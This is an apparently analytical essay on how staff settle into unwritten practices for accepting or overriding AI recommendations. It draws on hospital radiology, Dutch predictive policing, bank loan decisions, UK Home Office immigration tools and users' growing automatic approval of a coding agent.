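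The breast radiologists each typically assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. They glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them, often because they had already judged the spot harmless. They also disregarded the tool when it marked nothing. One explained that if an area worried you, "you couldn't use that information" to decide against a biopsy.

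The bone-age radiologists had looked forward to their tool. They normally compare a child's X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, so they report whole years. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and they could not see how anyone could be so exact. In one case, a radiologist judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, but the tool put him closer to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her own figure. Her colleagues rarely changed their minds either.

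All the radiologists opened the tool's results, so a manager who counted clicks would have seen three departments making full use of AI.

### What filled the gap

In their methods and findings, Lebovitz and colleagues mention no departmental rule on what to do when the tool disagreed with a radiologist, how much weight to give its marks or what to record. There may still have been one. The researchers collected medical notes, regulatory filings and vendor documents, but they don't list departmental policies among their material, and they were mainly interested in how experts cope with a tool that gives no reasons. But if the radiologists had been following a rule, it would be odd for nobody to mention it during 500 hours of observation, when disagreements with the tool were frequent and often frustrating.

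The closest thing to an official view came from a leader of AI research at the hospital, who thought a tool's results needed no explanation as long as users could see that it performed well. If so, disagreements should mostly resolve themselves. Yet the radiologists mostly disregarded the breast and bone-age tools, both of which had performed well. Published research found that the breast tool detected cancers about as well as trained radiologists, and the bone-age tool matched specialists' "normal" or "abnormal" verdicts in over 95 per cent of test cases.

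All three departments seem to have lacked a rule, so its absence cannot explain why they behaved differently. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could check. A radiologist trying to understand why the tool had circled something could look through many slices and settings on a CT scan, but an X-ray of a hand is a single picture. The researchers offer these factors as possibilities for others to test, and they would be hard to separate with only three departments. The breast radiologists, for instance, had the least time and also thought that their tool added little.

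The study supports the view that practice takes the place of missing rules. Each department had a stable and widely shared way of handling disagreements, and no one with authority appears to have chosen it. It is less clear whether these were informal rules. The breast radiologists may have dismissed the marks simply because they each had under three minutes, and in the cases described, nobody rebukes a colleague for taking a mark too seriously. The remark about biopsies comes closest to an informal rule, since "you couldn't" describes what a radiologist is allowed to do, not just what she tends to do. But it could also express ordinary medical caution that she learned long before the tool arrived.

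The researchers also observed these practices late, because the hospital had bought the lung and breast tools several years earlier and the first disagreements were long past. Only the bone-age tool, introduced in 2018, was new, and Lebovitz and colleagues think its users might yet learn to question its results more closely. Junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. The seniors may have passed on their practice, but working with the same caseload and screens could also explain the similarity.

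The researchers suggest that radiologists might look harder at a result they disagree with if some authority required them to explain why they overruled it. Nobody tested this at the hospital. In the breast department, radiologists would have had to give an explanation for most patients, and with under three minutes per case, they might well have used a stock phrase.

### Predictions that pass through other hands

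In the hospital, the radiologists who saw the AI result also made the diagnosis. In the Dutch police, another group handled the output before it reached the people making the decision, and that group ended up determining much of what the output would be.

The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts a week ahead where and when crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery are most likely. It divides the country into small squares and estimates the risk in each from 47 variables, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. It colours the riskier squares on a map, using darker colours for higher probabilities. National managers wanted local police managers to use the system to decide where to send patrols and specialist teams.

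A police manager can't tell from a dark square what to do about it, and he may not even know why it is dark. The managers found the system foreign, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists worked in a different building and rarely spoke to the managers. Even they could not always say why a square was dark, because the system made so many predictions from so much data.

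During the test phase, intelligence officers began helping the managers use the predictions. Waardenburg followed the officers at a station in a large Dutch city from October 2016 to April 2019, and published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. Waardenburg's dissertation describes the officers first as messengers, then as interpreters and finally as curators of the predictions. Near the end of the fieldwork, they collectively stressed the need to replace predictions.

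This case shows more of the five steps than the hospital does. The officers worked at separate stations but met regionally every month and nationally every six months. At first they used these meetings to compare best practices and share their difficulties making sense of the predictions. Newcomers learned from whoever knew the work, eventually including Waardenburg, who had come as an observer and ended up explaining the system to new intelligence officers.

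An earlier paper on this work, *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, describes how intelligence officers, whom the police had introduced only to support their colleagues, increasingly steered police action by their own judgement. Yet the police officers they advised became more convinced that algorithmic decisions were objective and superior.

Intelligence officers discarded or replaced some of the system's predictions before managers saw them, which would confuse anyone trying to measure how closely the police followed the system. A manager who accepted every recommendation from the intelligence desk might believe that he was following the algorithm. His acceptance rate would be 100 per cent, but it would leave out the predictions the officers had already rejected. A decision rule addressed only to him would not have applied to the officers' overrides.

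### A decision that staff cannot change

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) reports that the management of a large German bank decided in 2017 to leave loan decisions entirely to an AI tool, so loan consultants had no doubt about how much weight to give its output. A consultant enters the customer's data and clicks "make a decision", and the tool either grants the loan and sets its conditions or refuses it. Strictly speaking, the output is a decision rather than a recommendation, because the consultant cannot overrule it. But she still has to explain it to the customer in person, even when she thinks it is wrong.

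For this conversation, management had provided a page of bullet points, which the tool produced with each rejection to give the reasons. These did not always help. One consultant wondered how someone with an above-average income and no debts could be turned down, and what "unstable financial situation" could mean. Before 2017 he could have used his own judgement in such a case, but now he had to defend a decision he had not made and did not understand.

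The consultants improvised by keeping the screen turned away from the customer, leaving out the bullet points and giving their own reasons. If the page listed low income as the reason and the customer plainly earned enough, a consultant might blame a new threshold or a bad credit history. One said it was convenient to bring up inflation or the currency markets, since the customer had no way of knowing. Mayer and colleagues, who interviewed or talked with 55 consultants and 15 customers between 2019 and 2025, call this practice masking.

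The consultants masked partly to protect their jobs. They feared that customers who saw how little their adviser contributed would apply online, and that the bank would then need fewer advisers. But masking could leave customers with false explanations. The researchers watched one consultant blame a rejection on the customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. If there was none, the customer may have wasted time looking for it.

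Few customers argued with the consultants, since most applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, assumed the consultant knew best, and tried another bank if they were unconvinced. With so few objections to correct it, the practice was largely unchanged when the researchers last visited in 2025, though managers had begun to worry about how much value personal advice still had.

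The same study includes a plant-breeding company where things went differently. Its seed sorters had judged seeds by eye and hand until the company introduced AI sorting machines. When asked why a batch had failed, the sorters at first did what the loan consultants did and blamed the colour or the size, even if the model had used another criterion. But the supply chain managers who were asking had to decide which country to send each batch to, and they came back the following week with more questions. One complained in a team meeting that "colour" was not enough to plan with.

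The sorters responded by studying the machines' images. They noticed small features they hadn't used in sorting before, and learned to connect them with seeds that came up late or unevenly. What had started as an evasive answer became useful expertise. Part of it became official as their conversations with the managers turned into regular weekly meetings and they began to run training sessions on how to read the images.

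In the study's third case, a consumer-goods company, senior managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement. When an AI tool took over selecting candidates for interview, the recruiters displayed its scores and graphs instead of masking them. Mayer and colleagues explain both responses by the relationship between the experts and the people they served. Experts hid the output if they had a reputation to protect, while the recruiters, who lacked one, relied on the tool's. The rules staff work out for themselves therefore also reflect their own interests.

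### Whether improvisation makes the tools usable

Some researchers think that organisations should welcome this kind of improvising. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of a university project that used Microsoft Copilot to let non-technical staff ask questions about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log was on track to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the AI model could take in at once. The insider wrote a script that combined and summarised the data in shorter reports that Copilot could work with.

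Office politics took more effort than the programming. The insider said that a manager publicly questioned their job title, and that a senior leader demanded that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. The insider eventually took the project to academics in other faculties and a research centre.

Lee and colleagues argue that generative AI arrives unfinished and that workarounds like this one complete it, so organisations should not treat them as deviations. But they acknowledge that the script became part of a "shadow system" outside official control, and that nobody else could see the work that kept Copilot useful, because the insider developed the script in private. The account comes from one person describing their own project, and the manager might tell it differently.

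It is also mainly about integration. The script got the data into the model but did not settle what staff should do with an answers they doubted. It may have made that harder to decide, because users who don't know about the script can't know what the summaries leave out.

The lung radiologists and the seed sorters are better evidence for Li and Zhao's case for learning from use before fixing a rule. The radiologists' tool gave no reasons, and they made it useful by finding reasons themselves. Nobody could have written down the seed sorters' practice in advance, because it relied on patterns that no one had noticed yet.

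Improvisation may be necessary to make an AI tool usable, but it clearly isn't enough. Staff who improvise can end up inventing reasons for a rejected loan, or abandoning the tool. Waardenburg mentions a study by Azad and King of a pharmacy whose staff developed workarounds for a dispensing system until they could do without it.

Much seems to depend on whether the people improvising find out when they are wrong. The insider could see straight away whether Copilot could handle the shortened reports, and the seed sorters heard from the supply chain managers within days. A loan consultant whose explanation made no sense just lost a customer. The breast radiologists lacked full information about their patients' later health, so they could not tell how often they had been wrong to dismiss a mark.

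This explanation does not fit the lung radiologists well. They developed the most careful practice of the three departments, although nothing suggests that they knew more about their patients' later health. They did have a quicker kind of feedback. When the tool circled a spot, they could often tell whether it was right by looking at the scan again, and one of them said that it occasionally found something real that she had looked at and missed.

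## How software defaults and work targets act as rules

The staff in the last section worked out their rules partly by copying colleagues and swapping advice. A clerk who works alone can settle into an equally firm practice if the software makes one answer quicker to give than the other and her workload leaves no time for the slower one.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose a tool at a tax office recommends which taxpayers should get a penalty letter. The clerk can accept a recommendation with one click. To refuse it, she has to pick a reason from a menu, type a sentence of explanation and correct a second database so that the tool doesn't flag the same taxpayer again next week. Refusing takes four minutes longer. If she handles 60 cases a day and refuses a quarter of them, those 15 refusals add an hour to her day.

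Her daily target determines whether she can spare the hour. Suppose a case takes six minutes if she accepts the recommendation and ten if she refuses it, and she works seven hours, or 420 minutes. Sixty cases with 15 refusals fill her day exactly. If the office raises the target to 65, accepting everything takes 390 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes, enough for seven refusals at four extra minutes each. At 70 cases she has no time to refuse anything, even though the office has no target for accepting recommendations.

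The target also affects how carefully she reads. If reading the file takes five of the six minutes, she would save five hours a day by not reading, compared with one hour by never refusing. Making refusal as quick as acceptance would therefore help a clerk who has read the file and has doubts, but it would not encourage her to read the file in the first place.

Blame can also influence the clerk's choice, though it is harder to measure than time. If she refuses a recommendation, she has to put her name next to a reason she wrote herself, and her supervisor will read that reason first if the taxpayer turns out to be a fraudster. If she accepts a bad recommendation, she can say that she followed the system. Kornowicz and colleagues found that people expected more regret after departing from the usual practice, so she might worry about departing from it even if no supervisor asked her why. But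 fear of blame can also lead her to refuse, for instance where a wrong acceptance ends up in court and a wrong refusal goes unnoticed.

The extra work of overriding a tool does not always stop people from doing it. The bone-age radiologists overruled a tool that had already entered its answer in their draft reports, but they had firm views of their own, and changing one number can't have taken long. The four minutes probably matter most when the clerk has no strong view, hundreds of cases are waiting and nobody will look at the file again.

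### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses the tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out people for immigration action. Some versions recommend that staff prepare to remove a person from the country, and others recommend people on immigration bail for digital reporting. Much of what outsiders know about the tool comes from *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator by the campaign group Privacy International. The group obtained the Home Office's training manuals, with many passages blacked out, after about a year of freedom of information requests.

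Every version of IPIC requires a caseworker to accept or reject each recommendation, and most also let her put it on hold. To reject a recommendation, she has to choose a reason from a menu, but she doesn't have to explain an acceptance. The Home Office redacted most of the menu before releasing the removals manual, but left "reason not listed" visible, along with an optional box for an explanation. In the removals version, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation also has to update the department's other databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again.

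According to the removals manual, the reasons help to identify faults in the rules or the data. A designer could well ask for reasons only when staff disagree with the tool, without wanting to push anyone towards accepting. The extra work still falls on the caseworker who disagrees. Escalating a case also takes extra work, because the caseworker must give a reason for putting it on hold, such as wanting to consult a manager.

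In several versions, a caseworker has five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International counts this among the "design nudges" towards accepting, but it is weaker evidence than the menu. A longer period for undoing a rejection might make rejecting feel safer, and the period for acceptances may be short only because the department wants to get on with the action. However, staff have four times as long to reconsider a rejection, and the digital reporting manual tells them to change an acceptance only if they have made a mistake. It sets no such condition for reversing a rejection.

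The manuals give less guidance on the decision itself. They tell staff to accept a recommendation only where it is appropriate, and some tell them to check IPIC's data against the main case databases. Privacy International found no guidance on how to weigh, for example, a person's health against the prospect of removing them soon. One version of IPIC covers people who applied unsuccessfully to the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. Its manual does not explicitly tell staff to review the data before making their first decision, but does tell them to review it before changing that decision. Taken literally, this means caseworkers have to do more checking to change a decision than to accept a recommendation at the start.

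The Home Office gives a more reassuring account. In a dispute over the freedom of information requests, it told the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that a member of staff considers every recommendation, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records these statements and accepts the department's explanation that IPIC only makes recommendations. But the ICO was deciding whether the department could withhold information, and did not test how caseworkers behave.

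The department also pointed out that accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. If the same caseworker has to do that, accepting might take longer than rejecting. The published documents give no timings, so they don't show whether IPIC has a time difference similar to the tax clerk's four minutes.

IPIC applies business rules, which include or exclude cases on conditions that people have set. The Home Office says it is not trained, unlike a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data. This distinction helps explain where a recommendation came from, but a caseworker would face the same menu and deadlines if a neural network had produced it.

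The statement about targets doesn't rule out other kinds of pressure. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, an earlier article on the manuals, argues that targets and backlogs encourage officials to approve recommendations without looking, though it cites no caseload figures. The manuals contain one hint of a limit on rejections. A version of IPIC selects people whose details the Home Office may share with other public bodies, such as the health service, which can then charge them for treatment. Its manual tells managers to alert the team behind the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Such an alert is a good way to discover a faulty rule, but the manual doesn't make clear how many rejections are too many, and a caseworker who hears about the instruction may decide to stay well below that number. Privacy International describes no similar instruction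 about too many acceptances.

The same manual does include a proper check. After caseworkers finish a set of cases, a manager must sample both the accepted and the rejected ones, and can reverse either kind of decision. Other versions have weaker checks. For digital reporting, managers can download reports on how many people the department has moved to the new system, but these wouldn't show whether anyone had considered a particular person's circumstances.

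Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025, arguing that the human review is too superficial to count as meaningful under data protection law. It asked the ICO to make the Home Office stop using the tool or change how it uses it. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the claims. At the end of May 2026, the group's case summary, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still listed no outcome.

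The disclosures don't include an acceptance rate for IPIC. The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot mentions an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working, but Privacy International doesn't quote a figure. The group connects the increase with the risk of officials approving cases too readily. The increase could equally mean that IPIC found more suitable cases than staff had been finding by hand, as it was built to do. The Home Office could probably calculate the rate, since managers can run reports on up to six months of activity in the tool.

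The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often when they rejected a case. The menu may have lacked the reasons they needed, or choosing "not listed" may have been the quickest way past it. Either way, the caseworker spends time on the menu and the team that maintains the rules learns little from her answer.

### A form that leaves out an answer

Software can also influence a decision by leaving out one of the possible answers. The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool was used for foreign offenders who had to wear GPS ankle tags as a condition of immigration bail. Officials have to review each person's monitoring at least every three months. A caseworker entered details such as health problems and failures to charge the tag, and the tool combined these with a score for the harm of the person's offence. It then recommended either keeping the ankle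 tag (red) or moving the person to a handheld tracker that requires fingerprint scans several times a day (green), with no option to end monitoring.

The tool had no recommendation for ending the monitoring. The manuals told caseworkers to consider that possibility, but the tool's ready-made forms covered only keeping or changing the device. A caseworker who thought someone should no longer have a tracker would presumably have had to make the case from scratch. Moving someone to the handheld device required an authorising officer's approval. For decisions to keep the ankle tag, the manuals mention quality checks and feedback but no such approval.

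Privacy International cites Home Office figures for 1,768 reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the department said it was using the tool in all cases. The reviews ended monitoring altogether in 0.9 per cent of cases, or about 16, which Privacy International takes as a sign of defective human oversight. However, the law requires the Home Office to monitor these people unless doing so would be impractical or breach their human rights, so even a careful reviewer might seldom end it. The figure also doesn't show how often caseworkers disagreed with the tool about which device a person should have.

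Manual reviews may offer a better comparison. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient, and that staff have reviewed cases by hand since. If manual reviews of similar people ended monitoring much more often, the missing option would be a likely reason. Privacy International doubts that the tool was withdrawn, because a Home Office letter from May 2024 mentions a support tool. But the letter describes an earlier review whose date is blacked out, and that review may have taken place before August 2023.

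### Results that officials seldom change

For several years, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using a computer-scored interview. The profile determined what help a person could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they seldom did. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the basis for profiling in a statute, and the government later abandoned the system.

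Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers answer a questionnaire, and the software proposes a risk level that affects how much protection the person gets. Officers could change the proposed level but usually kept it. The interior ministry has since introduced VioGén 2.

Officials in the two countries may have had different reasons for leaving the result alone. A Polish clerk with a queue had to think about time. A Spanish officer would have had far more reason to fear blame for lowering a risk level than for raising it, because a person whose level was lowered might be killed soon afterwards. If fear of blame explains the pattern, most of the few changes officers made should have raised the risk level, whereas time pressure should have discouraged changes in both directions.

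A count of changed results can also miss disagreement. In both countries, officials helped to supply the answers that the software used to calculate its result. A clerk who expects the software to assign the wrong profile can enter a slightly different answer and then accept the result, so her override would be counted as an acceptance.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that a computer system at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the system did not deny anyone care because it dealt with claims after treatment.

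That reply concerns the harm to patients, who may still get the bill if their insurer refuses to pay. It doesn't address whether the doctors checked anything. A stronger defence would be that opening the file would have wasted the doctor's time if a claim depended only on whether one code matched another. To test this, independent doctors could read the files behind a random sample of denials. If they often found a good reason for the treatment that the codes had missed, the company's doctors should have been reading the files too.

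### How to interpret an acceptance rate

Two hypothetical offices, in Leeds and Bristol, each accept 980 out of 1,000 recommendations, an acceptance rate of 98 per cent. In Leeds, the tool is wrong 20 times and staff catch every mistake. In Bristol, the tool is wrong 100 times and staff catch 20 of the mistakes, so 80 people get a wrong decision. An office could also reach 98 per cent by refusing 20 good recommendations and accepting all the bad ones.

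As at the clinic, someone can tell the two apart by rereading a sample of accepted cases, preferably without seeing the recommendation. In a random sample of 100 acceptances, the reader would find no errors in Leeds and about eight in Bristol. Rarer errors require larger samples, because if 2 per cent of accepted cases are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors about 13 per cent of the time.

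Samples of this size are practical. A 2021 inspection report quoted by Privacy International describes a Home Office team that checked 100 cases a month before sharing people's details with other public bodies. But the stated aim was to confirm that the cases selected by the business rules met the rules' own conditions. A recommendation can follow the rules and still be wrong for the person concerned, so the reviewer has to judge the case itself as well as check it against the rules.

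Checking activity logs takes less work than rereading the files, and the logs are most useful when they show that staff did very little. If the tax clerk accepts 200 recommendations without opening a file, the log shows that she hasn't checked the evidence, but a record that she opened all 200 files doesn't show that she read any of them.

An office could also slip in some recommendations that it knows to be wrong, and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. If staff accept these as often as the others, they have stopped checking for that kind of error. The errors would have to be ones that a careful reader could spot from the file, and some should look ordinary, since staff might catch an obvious error, such as a taxpayer aged 140, and miss everything else. A less intrusive method is to track the acceptance rate when an update makes the tool worse. The rate should fall if staff are still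 checking.

The distinction could have legal consequences. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a credit score one company supplied to a bank could itself count as an automated decision. Although the bank formally made the choice, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Privacy International urges the ICO to take the same approach to the Home Office's tools. On the court's reasoning, a very high acceptance rate can bring a recommendation under the rules for automated decisions. But the rate alone does not show that the bank's staff never looked at an application, since the score may have been reliable.

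An output target can weaken checking without changing the acceptance rate. Suppose a software company tells its developers to double their output using AI. Before the change, developers propose 1,000 pieces of code a month. Reviewers merge 900 of them (accept them into the product) and later revert 18 (take them out again). Afterwards, developers propose 2,000, and reviewers merge 1,800 and revert 36. The merge rate is still 90 per cent and the revert rate 2 per cent.

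The company could be right to conclude that quality has held up. The flat revert rate is some evidence that the share of changes with obvious faults has not risen sharply, because developers usually soon revert code that crashes the product. But the number of reverts has doubled, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Unless the company has hired more reviewers or given them more hours, they now have half as much time for each proposal. The company cannot tell from the two rates whether reviewers have become more efficient or have stopped reading the code. To find out, it would need to measure how long they spend on changes of similar size and how many faults they find, and have someone else review a sample of merged code again.

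None of these methods can show whether the extra work of refusing keeps acceptance high. The tax office could find out by letting a randomly chosen half of its clerks refuse with a single click while the others continue to fill in the form. If the first group refuses more often, the form was reducing refusals. Someone would then have to reread the cases to see whether the additional refusals were right. If most were mistakes, the four-minute form had been stopping clerks from rejecting good recommendations without much thought.

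## How early practice becomes fixed

The clinic's radiologists began taking flags above 60 to the colleague next door because of one remark at lunch. If they could drop the practice as easily, the lack of a decision rule would do little lasting harm, because the clinic could write one at any time. The lasting harm therefore depends on whether people keep changing how they use a new tool or stop after a while, which researchers were studying long before hospitals bought AI.

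### The first few months

Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, examined how three manufacturing and service organisations introduced and then adapted new technology other than AI. They found that change came in bursts, whereas most earlier research had assumed that users improve a new tool gradually, along something like a learning curve.

The first burst followed the introduction of the technology, as users explored it and dealt with unexpected problems. According to *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, their companion article for managers, effort and attention fell dramatically after the first few months. Staff went back to their regular production work and took the technology for granted, along with the habits and assumptions that had formed around it. Problems they had not solved by then often became part of normal practice. Later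 bursts came when something unexpected happened or a user discovered something new.

Tyre and Orlikowski attribute the decline to routinisation, which increases with experience. After six months, the clinic's radiologists would know much more about their tool than they did at the start, including that it often flags harmless shadows on bedside X-rays. On this account, they would also be less likely to do anything about the false flags. They might have got used to dismissing every flag on a bedside X-ray, including the occasional one that marks a real tumour.

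This is a problem for a manager who waits to learn from experience before writing the decision rule. If staff stop adapting after three months and she writes the rule after six, she will be asking them to give up a settled practice. But she may be able to start another burst of adaptation herself. The companion article reports that several leading Japanese organisations showed the same uneven pattern as European and American firms, but their managers used it deliberately. The clinic could announce on the first day that it will reopen the question in month four, and set aside an afternoon for it.

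The study is over thirty years old and covered only three organisations, which is a small basis for a general law. In a master's thesis at MIT, Orsoni (1996) interviewed managers and employees in service units to show how the theory applied there, which is a weaker test than trying to refute it. Suppliers can also change AI tools overnight, which they could not do with most machinery in the early 1990s. An update might prompt staff to review their practice, or they might not notice it.

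A fall in the number of changes isn't always bad, since people also stop adjusting a practice once it works. Tyre and Orlikowski's finding is worrying because problems remained unsolved, which raises the question of why people stick with a practice that has known faults.

### Habit

Habit is the simplest explanation for why early practice becomes fixed, because the clinic's software provides the same cue every time. A radiologist who sees ten flags a day will see about 2,000 in a working year, each with the same box and button. If she has clicked "request CT" after most of them, she may intend to request fewer after a memo about unnecessary scans, but the same box and button can still prompt her to click.

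A department can keep a practice after the people who started it have left because new staff copy their colleagues. Habit cannot explain this, since a new trainee who has never seen the tool has no habit of using it.

### Routines that save discussion

Gersick and Hackman (1990), in *Habitual Routines in Task-Performing Groups*, define a group's habitual routine as responding to a kind of situation in much the same way each time without explicitly choosing that response over others. The routine saves time and spares members an argument about how to proceed.

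One of their examples is an Air Florida crew that ran through its checklist before taking off from Washington in a snowstorm in January 1982. At the item for engine anti-ice, the crew answered "off", the usual answer for pilots used to warm weather. The plane hit a bridge, and 78 people died. Radiologists at a clinic that requires them to "review every flag" could likewise complete each review out of habit, without thinking about the flag.

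Gersick and Hackman name five occasions on which groups are likely to change a routine: when the group meets a situation that is new to it, when it suffers a failure, when it reaches a milestone in its work, when someone intervenes and draws members' attention to how they operate, and when the group's structure changes.

Few of these are likely to happen at the clinic by chance. A software update creates a new situation, but the screen may look the same. A missed tumour is a failure, but it may take years to come to light, and by then nobody will connect it with a flag. The tool has no deadline to serve as a milestone. New trainees change the group every September, but they are there to learn the practice and are in a poor position to question it. That leaves intervention, which a manager can arrange at any time. The theory fits well with putting review dates in a decision rule, but Gersick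 and Hackman developed it from examples and earlier research and did not test whether such reviews work.

### Returns to doing what others do

A practice can also persist because it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, divide this process into three phases. At first an organisation has many options. Then an event, perhaps a small one, favours one option, and self-reinforcing effects make that option steadily more attractive. Eventually the organisation is locked in and finds it hard to switch even to a better option.

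They describe four of these effects, and all of them could operate at the clinic:

- Coordination: a radiologist can take a flag next door without explaining why, because her colleague does the same.
- Complementarity: the booking clerk keeps CT slots free for flagged patients, which makes ordering a scan easier and encourages more orders.
- Learning: the radiologists get quicker at the practice they have, so any alternative looks slow when they first try it.
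- Expectations: people follow the practice because they expect everyone else to go on following it.

Suppose a visit next door takes six minutes. Sending the image to a chest specialist through a shared list would take four minutes if the whole department did it, because the specialist would then check the list every hour. It would take ten minutes if only one radiologist did it, because she would have to phone the specialist and explain. So no radiologist gains by switching first, even though each would save two minutes if they all switched.

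This problem needs a different remedy than habit does. Pointing out a radiologist's habit to her might help her break it. Here, though, all the radiologists could know that the shared list is better and still reasonably not use it. They need somebody to set a date for everyone to switch.

Path dependence is a poor explanation for the tax clerk who works alone and accepts recommendations to avoid the extra four minutes that refusing takes, because she gains nothing from other clerks doing the same. If she still accepted nearly everything after the office removed the extra steps, habit would be a better explanation. Sydow and colleagues think lock-in usually leaves organisations some room for variation, so even in a department with a locked-in practice, the radiologists could argue about whether the limit should be 60 or 65 without ever questioning the visits next door.

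### When nothing goes wrong

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how NASA came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the seals. When it did, they analysed the damage and concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the next case of erosion seem more normal. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

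In Vaughan's account, NASA's staff mostly followed the agency's rules and documented their decisions, although people often use the phrase to mean rule-breaking. The staff had come to treat it as normal that the joint didn't behave as it was supposed to. Records and reviews therefore may not prevent drift. If the clinic's reviewer compares this quarter's dismissed flags with last quarter's, she may never notice a slow decline in care. She would have to compare them with a fixed standard, such as how two fresh readers interpret the same X-rays.

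Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Snook argues that the units involved had gradually moved away from written procedures as they adapted their practice to local needs, which he calls practical drift. This caused little trouble while the units worked separately, but when they met, each relied on the others to be following rules that they had stopped following. The same could happen at the clinic if the night shift stopped noting its first readings to save time, while the person who reviews disagreements assumed that a missing note meant there was no disagreement.

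*Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* describes a similar process in hospital software. Clinicians work around a design fault so well that the system appears to function, and the workaround becomes routine. People then take the absence of incidents as proof that there is no problem. If a patient is harmed, they focus on the last person who acted and overlook the fault that everyone had been working around.

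A run without incidents is weaker evidence that a practice is safe than it seems. Suppose that staff who dismiss flags after a quick glance miss one tumour per 1,000 flags dismissed. A department that dismisses 300 flags a year has about a 74 per cent chance of a year without a miss. If the rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 5 per cent. The chance of a year with no known misses is higher still if some misses go undetected.

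Snook's idea is harder to apply to an organisation that has no rule, because staff can't drift from a procedure that does not exist. They can still become less careful than they were in the first week, but nobody wrote down how careful they were then, so there is no standard by which to notice the drift.

### What users of a coding agent do over time

There is little evidence on how practice with AI tools develops over hundreds of uses. Some of the best comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings.

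Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5 per cent of turns at around ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically under a minute.

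Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step in advance. The interruptions make it hard to argue that these users have stopped paying attention, but not every interruption is a correction. When Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases users already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic does not break these categories down by experience, so the increase from 5 to 9 per cent could reflect closer supervision, less patience or harder tasks.

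The findings also call for caution because Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely leave it to work alone. The data cover individual users, so they can't show whether a team shares a practice. New users had to start with manual approval because it was the default, so some of the shift may only reflect people finding the setting they would have preferred from the start.

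The most experienced users were probably also unusual. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Users that keen may have favoured automatic approval from their first week. To show that people change, Anthropic would have to compare the same users' early and late sessions.

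Anthropic calls the shift gradual, but its chart may still show practice settling down, though more slowly than in the early burst Tyre and Orlikowski describe. The chart plots the number of sessions on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling takes up the same space. If automatic approval rises in a straight line on that chart, from 20 to 40 per cent between 50 and 750 sessions, it gains about five percentage points with each doubling. A user would then change as much between sessions 50 and 100 as between sessions 350 and 700.

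### Telling habit from learned reliance

A user who approves almost everything an AI tool recommends may be acting out of habit, or out of learned reliance, having found that the tool is nearly always right. The two look the same as long as the tool's accuracy doesn't change. If the tool gets worse, a user who relies on it because it has been accurate should start to accept less, whereas a user acting out of habit should carry on as before.

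This test works only if users can see the errors. Suppose an update raises the share of bad actions from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. If every bad action causes an immediate crash, a user will see about five crashes per 100 approvals and should soon notice the change. If only one bad action in ten is ever discovered, she will approve 200 actions, on average, before she sees an error. During that time her behaviour will look like habit, even if she is willing to change it.

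As a second test, the software company could change the cue by moving the approval button and rewording the request, while leaving the agent as it was. This should disrupt a habit, as the meeting room did in the popcorn experiment, but should matter little to someone who relies on the agent's record, which hasn't changed. Someone who responds to the new screen but ignores a visible fall in accuracy is acting out of habit.

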